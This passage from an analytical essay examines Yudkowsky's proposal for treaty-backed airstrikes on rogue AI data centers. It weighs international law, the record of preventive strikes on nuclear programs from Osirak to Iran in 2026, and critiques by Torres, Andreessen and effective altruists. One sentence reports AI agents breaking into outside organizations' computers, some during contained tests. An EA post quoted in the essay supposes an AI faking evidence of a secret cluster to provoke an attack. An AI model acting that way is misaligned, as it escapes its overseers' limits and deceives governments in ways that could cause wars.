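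In the same note, he concedes the critics' point that most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only the countries that sign them. He agrees that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it will strike a country outside the agreement, though he offers Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He defends the threat on the ground that the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily, because a single refusal would defeat it.

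This concession undermines the note Yudkowsky had written the day before, which defended his proposal as a call for law and treaty, with force that was lawful in the way police force is lawful. A treaty that doesn't bind the country under attack cannot by itself make the attack lawful. Some other rule would have to do that, perhaps a right of self-defense or a decision by the United Nations Security Council, and he doesn't name one. His remaining justification is that a coalition may attack because everyone will otherwise die. This is an argument from necessity, which a police officer doesn't normally need, though people who share his view of AI may find it sufficient.

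Yudkowsky was no more hopeful in his clarifications than in the essay. He called airstrikes on rogue data centers a horrible last resort and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

### "Bombing", "nuking" and the podcast remark

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that people still quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he never used. He blames some accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. When he objected, he says, they told him he had pretty much said it and the difference didn't matter. He replied that the difference must matter if it was worth lying about.

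He is right that the phrase is not a quotation. An airstrike on a building is a bombing, so a critic may fairly say "bomb" if they add that governments would carry out the strike, that a worldwide ban would already be in force, and that the target would be a site defying the ban. The phrase leaves out these conditions, so a reader might imagine someone blowing up an American data center tomorrow.

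Yudkowsky also says the claim that he proposed "nuking datacenters" is a fabrication. His history on this point is more awkward. Several weeks before the essay, he had appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman. The episode, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, came out on 20 February 2023. The exact recording date is unknown, but Adams mentions the chatbot Bard, which Google had announced on 6 February, so the conversation must have taken place in the two weeks before the release.

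Adams asked why countries could not agree to be careful with AI, as they had managed not to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought AI was a much harder problem. He compared it to a bomb that anyone could make from laundry detergent. A growing pile of detergent would produce gold until it was large enough to set the atmosphere on fire, and nobody could calculate how large that was. Governments would have to control the manufacture of detergent, prevent anyone from collecting too much of it and enforce the rule in every country. This is close to the program he later published in TIME, but in February he said he could see no way to achieve it.

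Then he asked what "the winning world" would even look like, and how anyone could get to a worldwide ban that held against North Korea. According to *Full Transcript*, a lightly edited text of the episode, he also asked how the United States and China could come to sign a treaty under which they would "both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a GPU cluster.

Yudkowsky retracted this remark on Twitter on 1 April 2023, the day after his note on nuclear weapons. He wrote that he "didn't remember saying that at all". He explained that he had been speaking off the cuff and trying to picture the end state of a world that had survived, without thinking about how to get there or endorsing a policy. At the time he had no hope that any such policy was possible, because he had not yet seen how people would receive the podcast. He acknowledged that the remark was easy to misunderstand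 and "wasn't good to say", and wrote, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example".

His explanation fits the transcript fairly well, since the remark is one of several despairing questions and he wasn't recommending anything to a government. But he did offer the treaty as part of what success would look like. The day before he recanted, he had told readers that anyone who accused him of proposing nuclear first use deserved less trust on every other subject. That was unfair to anyone who remembered the podcast, though fair to people who claimed to have read such a proposal in TIME.

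In 2026, a reader quoted the remark under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* to correct Yudkowsky's complaint about "nuking". The reader hadn't seen the recantation, and added it to the comment after someone else pointed it out. Another commenter defended the original words, arguing that Yudkowsky had imagined only the will to use nuclear weapons, not their use. That defense is poor by Yudkowsky's own account of threats, and the recantation is a better one.

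## Preventive strikes in law and in practice

Yudkowsky cited one historical strike in defense of his proposal, Israel's attack on Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq had bought from France and nearly finished building. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16 jets dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, and later research in Iraqi sources suggests that it made Iraq try harder to build a nuclear bomb. The raid still has a reputation as a clean success because Iraq never built one.

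### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members from threatening or using force against the territory or independence of any state. A country that refuses to join an AI treaty is almost certainly still a UN member, so the article protects it, and other countries cannot remove that protection by signing a treaty among themselves. Because the article also covers threats, if the airstrike would be illegal, so would the public warning that Yudkowsky wants governments to give beforehand.

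The Charter allows two exceptions. One, in Article 51, lets a state defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think this also permits a pre-emptive strike, which forestalls an imminent attack. They often judge imminence by a formula that the American statesman Daniel Webster devised in 1841, which required the need for self-defense to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A preventive strike targets a danger that may arise later, and few lawyers accept it as self-defense.

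Other states would have little basis under Article 51 for striking a GPU cluster under construction. Its owners aren't attacking anybody, and if their AI killed everyone, by Yudkowsky's own account they would have done it by accident. Some lawyers, with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in mind, argue that a threat becomes imminent at the last chance to stop it. That standard suits Yudkowsky better, because he believes nobody will get a second chance. But it still requires that someone be preparing an armed attack, and other states would usually have later chances to stop a cluster that is still being built.

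The second exception is force authorized by the Security Council. The Council can declare a threat to the peace, impose sanctions and, if it thinks sanctions inadequate, allow states to use force, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Its decisions can bind every UN member, whatever treaties that member has signed. In 2004 it used this power to order all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle impose a worldwide limit on training runs in the same way, which would supply the legal authority missing from Yudkowsky's notes.

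A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. If the United States and China both feared large training runs and a small country refused to stop them, the Council might well agree to act. In Yudkowsky's example, the country that refuses is Russia, which would veto the resolution.

His last resort was an argument from necessity. International law recognizes a plea of necessity, but the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 exclude it for breaches of the most basic norms. The Commission counted the ban on aggression among those norms. An alliance might still decide that survival matters more than the UN Charter, but it could not then describe its airstrike as lawful force.

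According to West Point's Modern War Institute, Israel claimed self-defense for its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor and said it had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown. The UN Security Council rejected the defense twelve days after the raid. Its *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, told Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats, and found Iraq entitled to compensation. All fifteen members voted in favor, including Israel's ally the United States, according to the Council's voting record. The resolution contained no sanctions, so a government deciding whether to copy Israel might conclude that breaking this law has fairly mild consequences.

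The Osirak raid also reversed the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, because a country outside the agreement bombed one inside it. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, while Israel had never joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had testified that its safeguards in Iraq were working. The Council called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system.

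A better precedent for enforcement came in January 1993, when the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, near Baghdad, to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspections. Fuhrmann reports that the attack significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. But Iraq had lost a war two years earlier and was bound by Security Council resolutions, and lawyers still dispute whether those resolutions gave other states continuing authority to use force.

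### Osirak's effect on Iraq

Two days after the raid, Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said publicly that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have had three to five bombs within about four years. This was probably wrong. *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq*, a 2012 article from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a study by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found that Osirak was poorly designed for making weapons-grade plutonium. Even if Iraq had evaded the inspectors and the French technicians on site, it might have needed until well into the 1990s to make enough for one bomb.

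The most detailed account comes from the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who reconstructed the program from new Iraqi sources. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route to a bomb, but also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Ten years later that program, though very inefficient, had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had wanted the reactor to gain know-how it could use if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors.

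American analysts suspected much of this at the time. A State Department assessment from August 1981, quoted in The Independent (2021), concluded that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in acquiring a weapon. After the 2003 invasion, the official American investigation found that the loss of the reactor had pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s (Duelfer Report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

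Reiter's figures show that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, but not how much of that growth the raid caused. Saddam already thought before the raid that Iraq should have nuclear weapons some day, and the war with Iran gave him another reason to want them for most of the 1980s. The evidence from inside the program is more persuasive than these totals, because Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's pursuit of a weapon was "directionless and disorganized" just before the attack and far more determined after it.

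Defenders of the raid can still point out that Saddam never got a nuclear bomb. The CNAS article attributes this to luck, since he would probably have had one by the mid-1990s if he had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and set off a war that exposed the program. Braut-Hegghammer thinks both sides' accounts are incomplete. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) reports that she also considers Iraq's case unique and warns against using it to predict the effects of a strike on another country.

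### Sixteen attacks, and Syria

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) looked beyond Iraq in *Attacking the Atom*, examining whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target's progress toward a bomb. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays, but raids during a war already under way were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

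Some of the wartime cases show how hard it can be to destroy a single target. In 1942, British commandos failed to destroy the plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German nuclear program. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943 and set production back by a few months. The Germans then tried to ship the heavy water home, and saboteurs sank the ferry. In 1991, the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites for weeks but missed some because it did not know they existed.

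The finding about peacetime strikes deserves caution because there had been only two. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) identifies them as Israel's raids on Osirak and, in 2007, on Syria. Israel also chose to strike programs that each depended on one vulnerable building, and strikes on less vulnerable programs would probably achieve less.

Syria offers stronger evidence that preventive strikes can work. In September 2007 Israeli jets heavily damaged a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have built another. Few leaders condemned the raid. Israel did not admit to it for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to save face without retaliating. Yudkowsky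 wants governments to announce their intentions publicly in advance. That might deter a country from building a rogue data center, but a leader who had defied a public ultimatum would find it much harder not to retaliate after a strike.

Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that strikes have delayed nuclear programs when they came long before the danger was imminent, which is also when the attacker's legal case is weakest. Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that whether a country recovers from a strike depends on how advanced its nuclear program is. A country that has barely started may give up, because rebuilding costs too much and foreign suppliers become wary. A country halfway to making its own nuclear fuel might give up or rebuild. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent, so an attack may lead it to build a bomb sooner. In 2011 she cited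 Iran as an example of this last group.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. They demonstrated far more than the Osirak strike had about what aircraft can do to heavily protected buildings.

The attackers had much less success controlling what remained. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors back into the bombed sites in the seventeen months since the strikes. Iran had also not disclosed what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at an undamaged power station.

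The campaign may even have kept inspectors from locating an entire enrichment plant. Iran declared the new site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency has said it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers also hit.

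The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and struck its nuclear facilities once more. One of their chief aims was to prevent Iran from building a nuclear bomb. In August, Jakes (2026) reported in The New York Times that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the nuclear program but had not stopped it (*Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*). The IAEA had estimated in February that Iran's stockpile near Isfahan held about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent. After a few weeks of further processing, that would be enough for nine or ten bombs.

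The strikes don't seem to have made Iran's leaders more accommodating. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei was killed on the first day of the war and succeeded by his son Mojtaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports that American intelligence agencies believe Mojtaba is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was. Given how he came to power, he might have felt that way even without the attacks on nuclear sites. Iran was not known to have built a bomb by November 2026, so people who judge the strikes by that standard alone can still defend them, but those who care about knowing where the nuclear material is will think the strikes did more harm than good.

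### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in the first days of the 2026 war, as part of Iran's retaliation against American allies. Amazon first said that "objects" had struck one of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and caused sparks and a fire, then acknowledged drone strikes on 2 March. In a post reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, the company reported structural damage, interrupted power and, at some sites, fires that had to be put out. It expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

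Amazon's statements do not give the number of chips the drones destroyed. That number matters for a ban on training because a strike that left the GPUs intact would only delay the owner, who could repair the power supply or move the chips elsewhere. To remove computing capacity for good, an attacker would have to wreck the data halls themselves, and would probably kill more of the people working there.

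In the wider war, the United States and Iran had a preliminary peace deal by the middle of June, according to Sullivan's *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), but American forces were striking Iran again in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that US intelligence analysts saw the two countries as stuck in an indefinite limbo between peace and war, and thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. By September the war was escalating, and President Trump had repeatedly threatened to hit another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). The 2026 attack on Iran was far larger than a raid on one building, so it is a poor guide to how likely such escalation would be after a strike like Osirak.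 It does show that a country under attack may retaliate against other countries' data centers.

### From reactors to data centers

A giant data center is more like Osirak than like an Iranian enrichment plant. Satellites can easily find the largest AI sites, whereas centrifuges need so little space and electricity that they can fit in a tunnel. Governments argued about Osirak's purpose even though inspectors had been inside it, and they would have even less evidence about the purpose of a half-built cluster.

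A data center's visibility also depends on its builder not expecting an attack. Iraq replaced one conspicuous reactor with scattered, undeclared enrichment sites, and Iran spread out its nuclear program and built parts of it underground. A country that had lost a data center, or seen a neighbor lose one, would have good reason to put the next one under a mountain or divide the work among smaller sites, so even if the first strike were easy, later ones might be much harder.

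How quickly the target could rebuild would depend mostly on chips. Iraq bought Osirak in 1976 and was still finishing it in 1981, and after the strike France refused to supply another. Data centers can be built much faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a cluster of 100,000 GPUs running in Memphis in about four months. But a country that lost its GPUs and couldn't buy more would be unable to rebuild, so tracking every GPU sold, as Yudkowsky demands, would probably do more lasting good than an airstrike. In Braut-Hegghammer's terms, a small importer of chips is like a state with one foreign reactor, while China, which designs and manufactures its own AI chips, is closer to a state with a complete fuel cycle.

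Bombing is nearly useless against a model that already exists, because a government could copy the weights to another continent in advance. Iran's uranium survived the destruction of the plants that enriched it, but unlike model weights, it weighs hundreds of kilograms and somebody has to guard it. Developers save unfinished weights at intervals during training so that they can resume after a fault. If they had another cluster, they could also resume after an air raid.

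Allies who wanted to stop a training run would therefore do best to strike before it began, as Yudkowsky's wording about a country that "is building" a cluster implies. An earlier strike accomplishes more, but there is less evidence that anyone was doing anything wrong. Kreps and Fuhrmann found a milder form of this paradox.

An early strike would also hit a site with many innocent uses. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection because damage to them can release radiation. Data centers don't pose that danger and lack that special protection, so in that respect they are better targets. But the protocol also prohibits attacks on a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action. A data center where a company trains a commercial chatbot would be hard to justify as a target under that rule, however dangerous the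 chatbot's successor might be.

Even a successful strike may not delay a program for long enough. In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then America's top military officer, estimated that an Israeli attack would set Iran's nuclear program back by a couple of years. Yudkowsky wants a halt of at least thirty years. If each strike on a determined country delayed it by two years, the allies would need fifteen successful strikes in a row. With a 90 percent chance of success each time, the chance that all fifteen worked would be about one in five. The real odds might be better, since a country could give up after the first attack, or worse, since later targets would be harder to find. The world can live with partial success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and has survived North Korea's bomb, but on Yudkowsky's premises a single failure to stop a rogue AI project would kill everyone.

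### Nuclear-armed targets

Osirak, al-Kibar, the Iranian sites and nearly every other target in Fuhrmann's history belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. The exception is Dimona, the Israeli town whose nuclear facility is widely thought to have produced an arsenal that Israel has never acknowledged. Iraq fired Scud missiles at the facility in 1991 and missed by a wide margin. On 21 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit a building in the town, and Iran called the strike retaliation for an attack on its enrichment complex at Natanz, as AFP's *Iran missile hits Israeli town home to nuclear site after Natanz strike* (2026) reported. Israel denied carrying out the Natanz attack. The IAEA had no indication of damage to the research center, according to Michigan Public's *Trump threatens to 'obliterate' Iran's power plants* (2026).

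Israel did not respond with nuclear weapons on either occasion, and neither did Russia when Ukrainian drones destroyed some of its strategic bombers in June 2025. These cases support Yudkowsky's hunch that a nuclear power would hesitate to answer a conventional missile with a nuclear one. But they are weak evidence for his plan, because none of the attacks deprived the target of a program it considered vital, and no attacker had announced that it would strike again.

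Governments have considered bombing nuclear-armed rivals. Some American officials and experts urged strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test. Neither country attacked. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a statistical study of attacks and near-attacks between 1941 and 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation does not generally deter states that feel threatened enough. That suggests leaders who believed a foreign AI training run would kill them might strike despite the risk. But the actual strikes were overwhelmingly against countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the finding is weak evidence about strikes on countries that could.

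Yudkowsky's own example is North Korea. In 1994 the United States was, in the words of its defense secretary, William Perry, "prepared to risk a war" to stop the North Korean nuclear program, but it settled for a diplomatic bargain. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites since. The United States and China, the two countries best placed to build a superintelligence, also have nuclear weapons, which they first tested in 1945 and 1964 respectively.

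## Critics who read the essay as a license for preventive violence

Some of Yudkowsky's critics thought his reasoning could justify far worse than one airstrike. The philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case for this in *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (Truthdig, 2023). Torres argued that people who expect a near-perfect future, and who judge actions by their total consequences, can persuade themselves to commit almost any atrocity that seems to protect that future.

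### Torres's warning

Torres used to be a longtermist who, for about a decade, published dozens of articles defending the view. They also once wrote for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. Their worries began in 2018. In December 2019, they wrote on social media that wide acceptance of longtermism would lead to a catastrophe, and two years later they published a long critique in Aeon magazine.

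Torres later criticized a broader group of movements, for which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres treats these as one ideology whose followers want enhanced "posthumans" to colonize space and run computer simulations full of happy digital people.

Torres described how this vision could lead to violence in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview by Esther Menhard for the German site netzpolitik.org a month after the TIME essay. In Torres's account, a sincere believer thinks utopia is near and sees somebody standing in the way. The believer doesn't want to hurt anyone, but the stakes seem so large that killing ten people, or ten million, looks like a regrettable necessity. Torres pointed out that earlier utopian movements had justified terrorism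 and genocide in this way.

In Truthdig, Torres wrote that the danger was no longer hypothetical, because the movement had become rich and influential and some of its members had begun to talk about force. Torres's main evidence was the TIME essay, summarized as a call for a treaty that would authorize military strikes on countries that might be developing AGI, even at the risk of nuclear war. That summary is broadly accurate. Torres acknowledged that Yudkowsky opposed nuclear first strikes, but asked what difference that made if a conventional strike led to nuclear war anyway.

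Torres also cited leaked minutes from an invitation-only workshop on AI safety in Berkeley in late 2022. One participant had suggested "be Ted Kaczynski", after the American who killed three people with homemade bombs. Another entry read "We kill all AI researchers". Torres conceded that the participants may not have been serious, and a suggestion to mail bombs to DeepMind and OpenAI ended in "lol". MIRI was not directly involved, although Yudkowsky reportedly attended a party afterward. Torres held him partly responsible for making such talk seem normal. The workshop took place months before the TIME essay, so the essay can't have influenced what was said there, though his earlier writing may have.

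### Bostrom, Häggström and the lunatic in Germany

Torres traced the essay's reasoning to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom recommended that states stay ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort. In his scenario, a laboratory has learned to build objects atom by atom, and others will soon be able to make self-copying devices that could destroy the biosphere. Most countries agree to regulate the technology and try to persuade the few that refuse. If persuasion fails, they use force or threaten to use it. Bostrom argued that a country developing such a technology without adequate regulation commits aggression even if it attacks nobody, and that the need to save humanity overrides its sovereignty.

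Yudkowsky's plan is much the same as Bostrom's, with AI in place of nanotechnology. The resemblance is good evidence for Torres's view that preventive force was part of the literature on existential risk long before 2023. Bostrom called the action pre-emptive, though most lawyers would call it preventive. He limited it to an extreme case in which doing nothing would very probably lead to catastrophe.

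That limit matters because Torres's most alarming argument concerns tiny probabilities. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom conservatively estimated that the future could contain 10^16 human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Torres concluded that, on Bostrom's view, anyone forced to choose between such a tiny reduction and saving billions of living people should choose the reduction. Bostrom was comparing the value of outcomes, and he called his priority on existential risk a rule of thumb because other moral aims also matter. He did not say that anyone may kill a million people, but a reader who thinks the right action is always the one with the best expected result could reach that conclusion from his numbers.

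The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, generally sympathetic to longtermism, raised this problem in his book *Here Be Dragons*. He imagined the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany was building a doomsday weapon and had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, but that it knew nothing else about him. A president who took Bostrom's calculation literally might decide to kill everybody in Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians using such calculations as a guide. Torres first became worried in 2018 because of Häggström's book.

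With 10^16 future lives at stake, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to ten billion expected deaths, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. If a president counted only people now alive, the figure would be about eight thousand, and the same calculation would not justify the attack.

Torres called the German scenario "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky advocated, but the two cases differ greatly. Häggström's president knowingly kills about eighty million people to remove a tiny risk. Yudkowsky would destroy a building, and accept some risk of war, to stop a technology that he thinks would almost certainly kill everyone. The cases would be more alike if the allies bombed clusters that had almost no chance of producing a superintelligence, which the essay does not rule out because it sets no minimum size for a target.

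In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar gave a popular version of Torres's argument. He wrote that anyone who hopes for 10^58 future minds will regard a billion deaths today as insignificant, and that this explains why Yudkowsky and Bostrom are so comfortable with mass suffering. This is a poor explanation of Yudkowsky's position, because he puts the probability of extinction close to one and so doesn't need to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number. He coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for arguments that do so, because he thought something must be wrong with them.

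Haldar made a better point about enforcement. He argued that governments would have to inspect every data center, supervise every chip factory, and eventually police all computing, since ordinary processors can also train an AI. A ban on giant training runs would require much less, because there are few giant data centers and very few factories that make the best chips. But Yudkowsky wants the limit on computing power for training to fall as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller machines.

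### How many people may die

Three days after TIME published the essay, someone on Twitter asked Yudkowsky, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" He replied that there should be enough survivors in close contact to form a viable breeding population, "with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

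Torres cited estimates that a viable population might need between 150 and 40,000 people, and concluded that Yudkowsky would allow more than eight billion to die. Yudkowsky later deleted the reply because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. A reader on LessWrong agreed that the reply did not support a first strike, but still thought it fair to infer that Yudkowsky would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI.

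That inference seems right. Yudkowsky had to name a limit, and he put it just short of extinction. He was presumably picturing a choice where everyone dies if AGI arrives, so 40,000 survivors are better than none. But no government would be certain that it faced that choice. If AI had even a ten percent chance of sparing everyone, a war that left 40,000 people alive would be thousands of times worse for people living today. Someone could favor the war only if they were almost certain of extinction or cared a great deal about what the survivors' descendants might do.

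The phrase about the stars suggests that Yudkowsky did care about a future in space, so the reply is better evidence for Torres than anything in TIME, where he never appeals to one. Still, it was a quick answer to a hostile hypothetical question. Yudkowsky joked that he would lose all his magic powers if he ever failed to answer an absurd hypothetical honestly. One sympathetic writer admired the honesty but thought at least two of his answers that week were wrong and unwise to publish.

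Other LessWrong readers defended Yudkowsky by comparing his position to nuclear deterrence, in which nuclear powers already threaten to kill hundreds of millions of people to prevent an enemy's victory. The reader who had criticized him answered that making a threat so that nobody has to carry it out is different from preferring the devastation. Yudkowsky's reply expressed a preference and included no threat that might have prevented the deaths.

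### The Wuhan laboratory

Someone also asked Yudkowsky whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan center that was studying pathogens in 2019. He put the chance that the center had killed a few million people, through a leak that started the COVID-19 pandemic, at roughly 50 percent. If he could bomb it secretly, he wrote, "I probably do and then throw up a lot." If people would find out, he thought bombing it would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AGI, since nobody would know why he had done it. He added that he could think of better uses for "the hypothetical time machine". Torres quotes the exchange without a date and does not report that Yudkowsky deleted it.

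The time machine makes this a question about hindsight, and many people would at least hesitate if they could go back and prevent millions of deaths. Yudkowsky's answer is still hard to reconcile with his insistence on lawful force. He imagined acting himself, in secret and without any state's authority, and gave his reputation as the reason not to do it openly. He did not mention the law or the people in the building, although the remark about throwing up suggests he found the idea horrible.

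If there was a leak in Wuhan, it came from one place, and destroying that place beforehand might have prevented it. Yudkowsky believes that AI has no single place whose destruction would stop it. His position on AI is therefore consistent with his answer about Wuhan, but this also suggests that he rejects private violence against AI companies partly because it would fail. If someone persuaded him that one secret attack would stop superintelligence for good, the Wuhan answer is some evidence that he would at least be tempted.

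### Andreessen's charge

Ten weeks after the TIME essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Torres thought that people like Yudkowsky were too attached to a technological utopia, while Andreessen thought they were obstructing it. Andreessen said he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

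Andreessen did not name Yudkowsky, but he described people who wanted restrictions "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He wrote that he normally avoided questioning people's motives but would do so here because their position was so extreme and they were "already calling for physical violence". He thought that some AI developers exaggerated the danger to make their own work seem important, and that professional safety researchers were paid to be alarmed. He also wrote that concern about AI risk had become a cult. He described it as one of many apocalyptic movements whose members expect a sudden transformation of the world, and warned that some cults end in violence and death.

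Andreessen made an important error when he listed "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the events he thought the cult was hoping for. Yudkowsky had publicly ruled out such strikes two months earlier. Andreessen's suspicion of paid experts also applies to him, since AI is central to many of the startups he invests in, according to *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023), but neither side's motives show whether AI is dangerous.

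Andreessen asked what observation could prove the fear wrong and how anyone would know that a dangerous threshold was near. These are fair questions, because Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate where the threshold lies. But being unable to locate a danger is a bad reason to assume that it is far away. Andreessen also argued that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and so cannot have goals. But a system does not have to be alive to cause harm in pursuit of a task. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the computers of outside organizations, in some cases during tests that were supposed to be contained.

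Torres also used the word "cult", and quoted a prominent member of the San Francisco scene who called it a "full grown apocalypse cult". But Torres and Andreessen have limited common ground. Torres and Gebru count Andreessen as a TESCREAList too, and he wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, while Torres wanted them to stop. Their agreement that Yudkowsky's plan is violent doesn't mean they agree about whether his fear is reasonable.

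### The charge of nuclear brinkmanship

Some effective altruists who took the risk from AI seriously also opposed the plan. One of them wrote a detailed post on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the essay appeared. The writer conceded that the plan might make sense for someone nearly certain of doom, but argued that it was a terrible idea for most of the forum's members, who were not.

In the post's example, China threatened conventional airstrikes on Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI. The writer expected American leaders to refuse, and thought they would probably speed up their AI work to see if it could help defend the country, neglect safety in the rush, and hide their data centers. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war. A coalition with a treaty would face the same choice with any nuclear power that refused to join.

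The writer also noticed that the plan assumes most major governments are terrified of AI. Those governments could spend billions or even trillions of dollars on alignment research and put far more scientists to work on it. They could also cut a holdout off from chips, trade and the internet. The risk from AI would then probably be lower than it is today, and so would the benefit of an airstrike. Anyone who thinks money and talent would help should find this a strong objection. Yudkowsky would reply that safety research may take decades however many people work on it, but he gives little evidence that it could not go faster.

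The post also imagined a small country, such as Uganda, building a medical AI to fight a disease that is killing its people. Countries with which it has no treaty order it to stop, and then bomb it. The writer thought this was wrong, even if the attackers offered compensation. Yudkowsky had considered an exception for biological research but was willing to drop it, so his policy would apply to Uganda if the project needed a large cluster.

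Finally, the post suggested that an AI that wanted to kill people could exploit the policy simply by spreading false evidence of a secret Russian cluster and waiting for the allies to attack. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an "entirely false" intelligence report that was partly generated by AI. Nobody has suggested that the AI intended this, but the incident showed that a false report can bring two nuclear powers close to a clash before anyone checks it.

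VICE objected that nuclear weapons exist and their effects are well known, while the AI Yudkowsky feared was hypothetical and might never arrive. That contrast was stronger in 2023 than it is now, though people still have far better evidence about the effects of nuclear war than about the intentions of a superintelligence.

### From preventing extinction to permitting violence

The writer Mike Solana combined two common accusations. He warned that people who feared AI would get someone killed, and he also argued that they could not really believe what they said, since otherwise they would already be killing people. Both accusations assume that belief in the danger leads directly to violence. A complete argument would need at least six premises:

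1. Unless someone intervenes, AI will probably kill everyone.
2. Preventing extinction matters more than preventing any smaller disaster, including a nuclear war.
3. If violence would prevent a greater loss, no right or law forbids it.
4. The violence would in fact prevent extinction.
5. Nothing less violent would work.
6. Anyone who accepts the argument may act on it.

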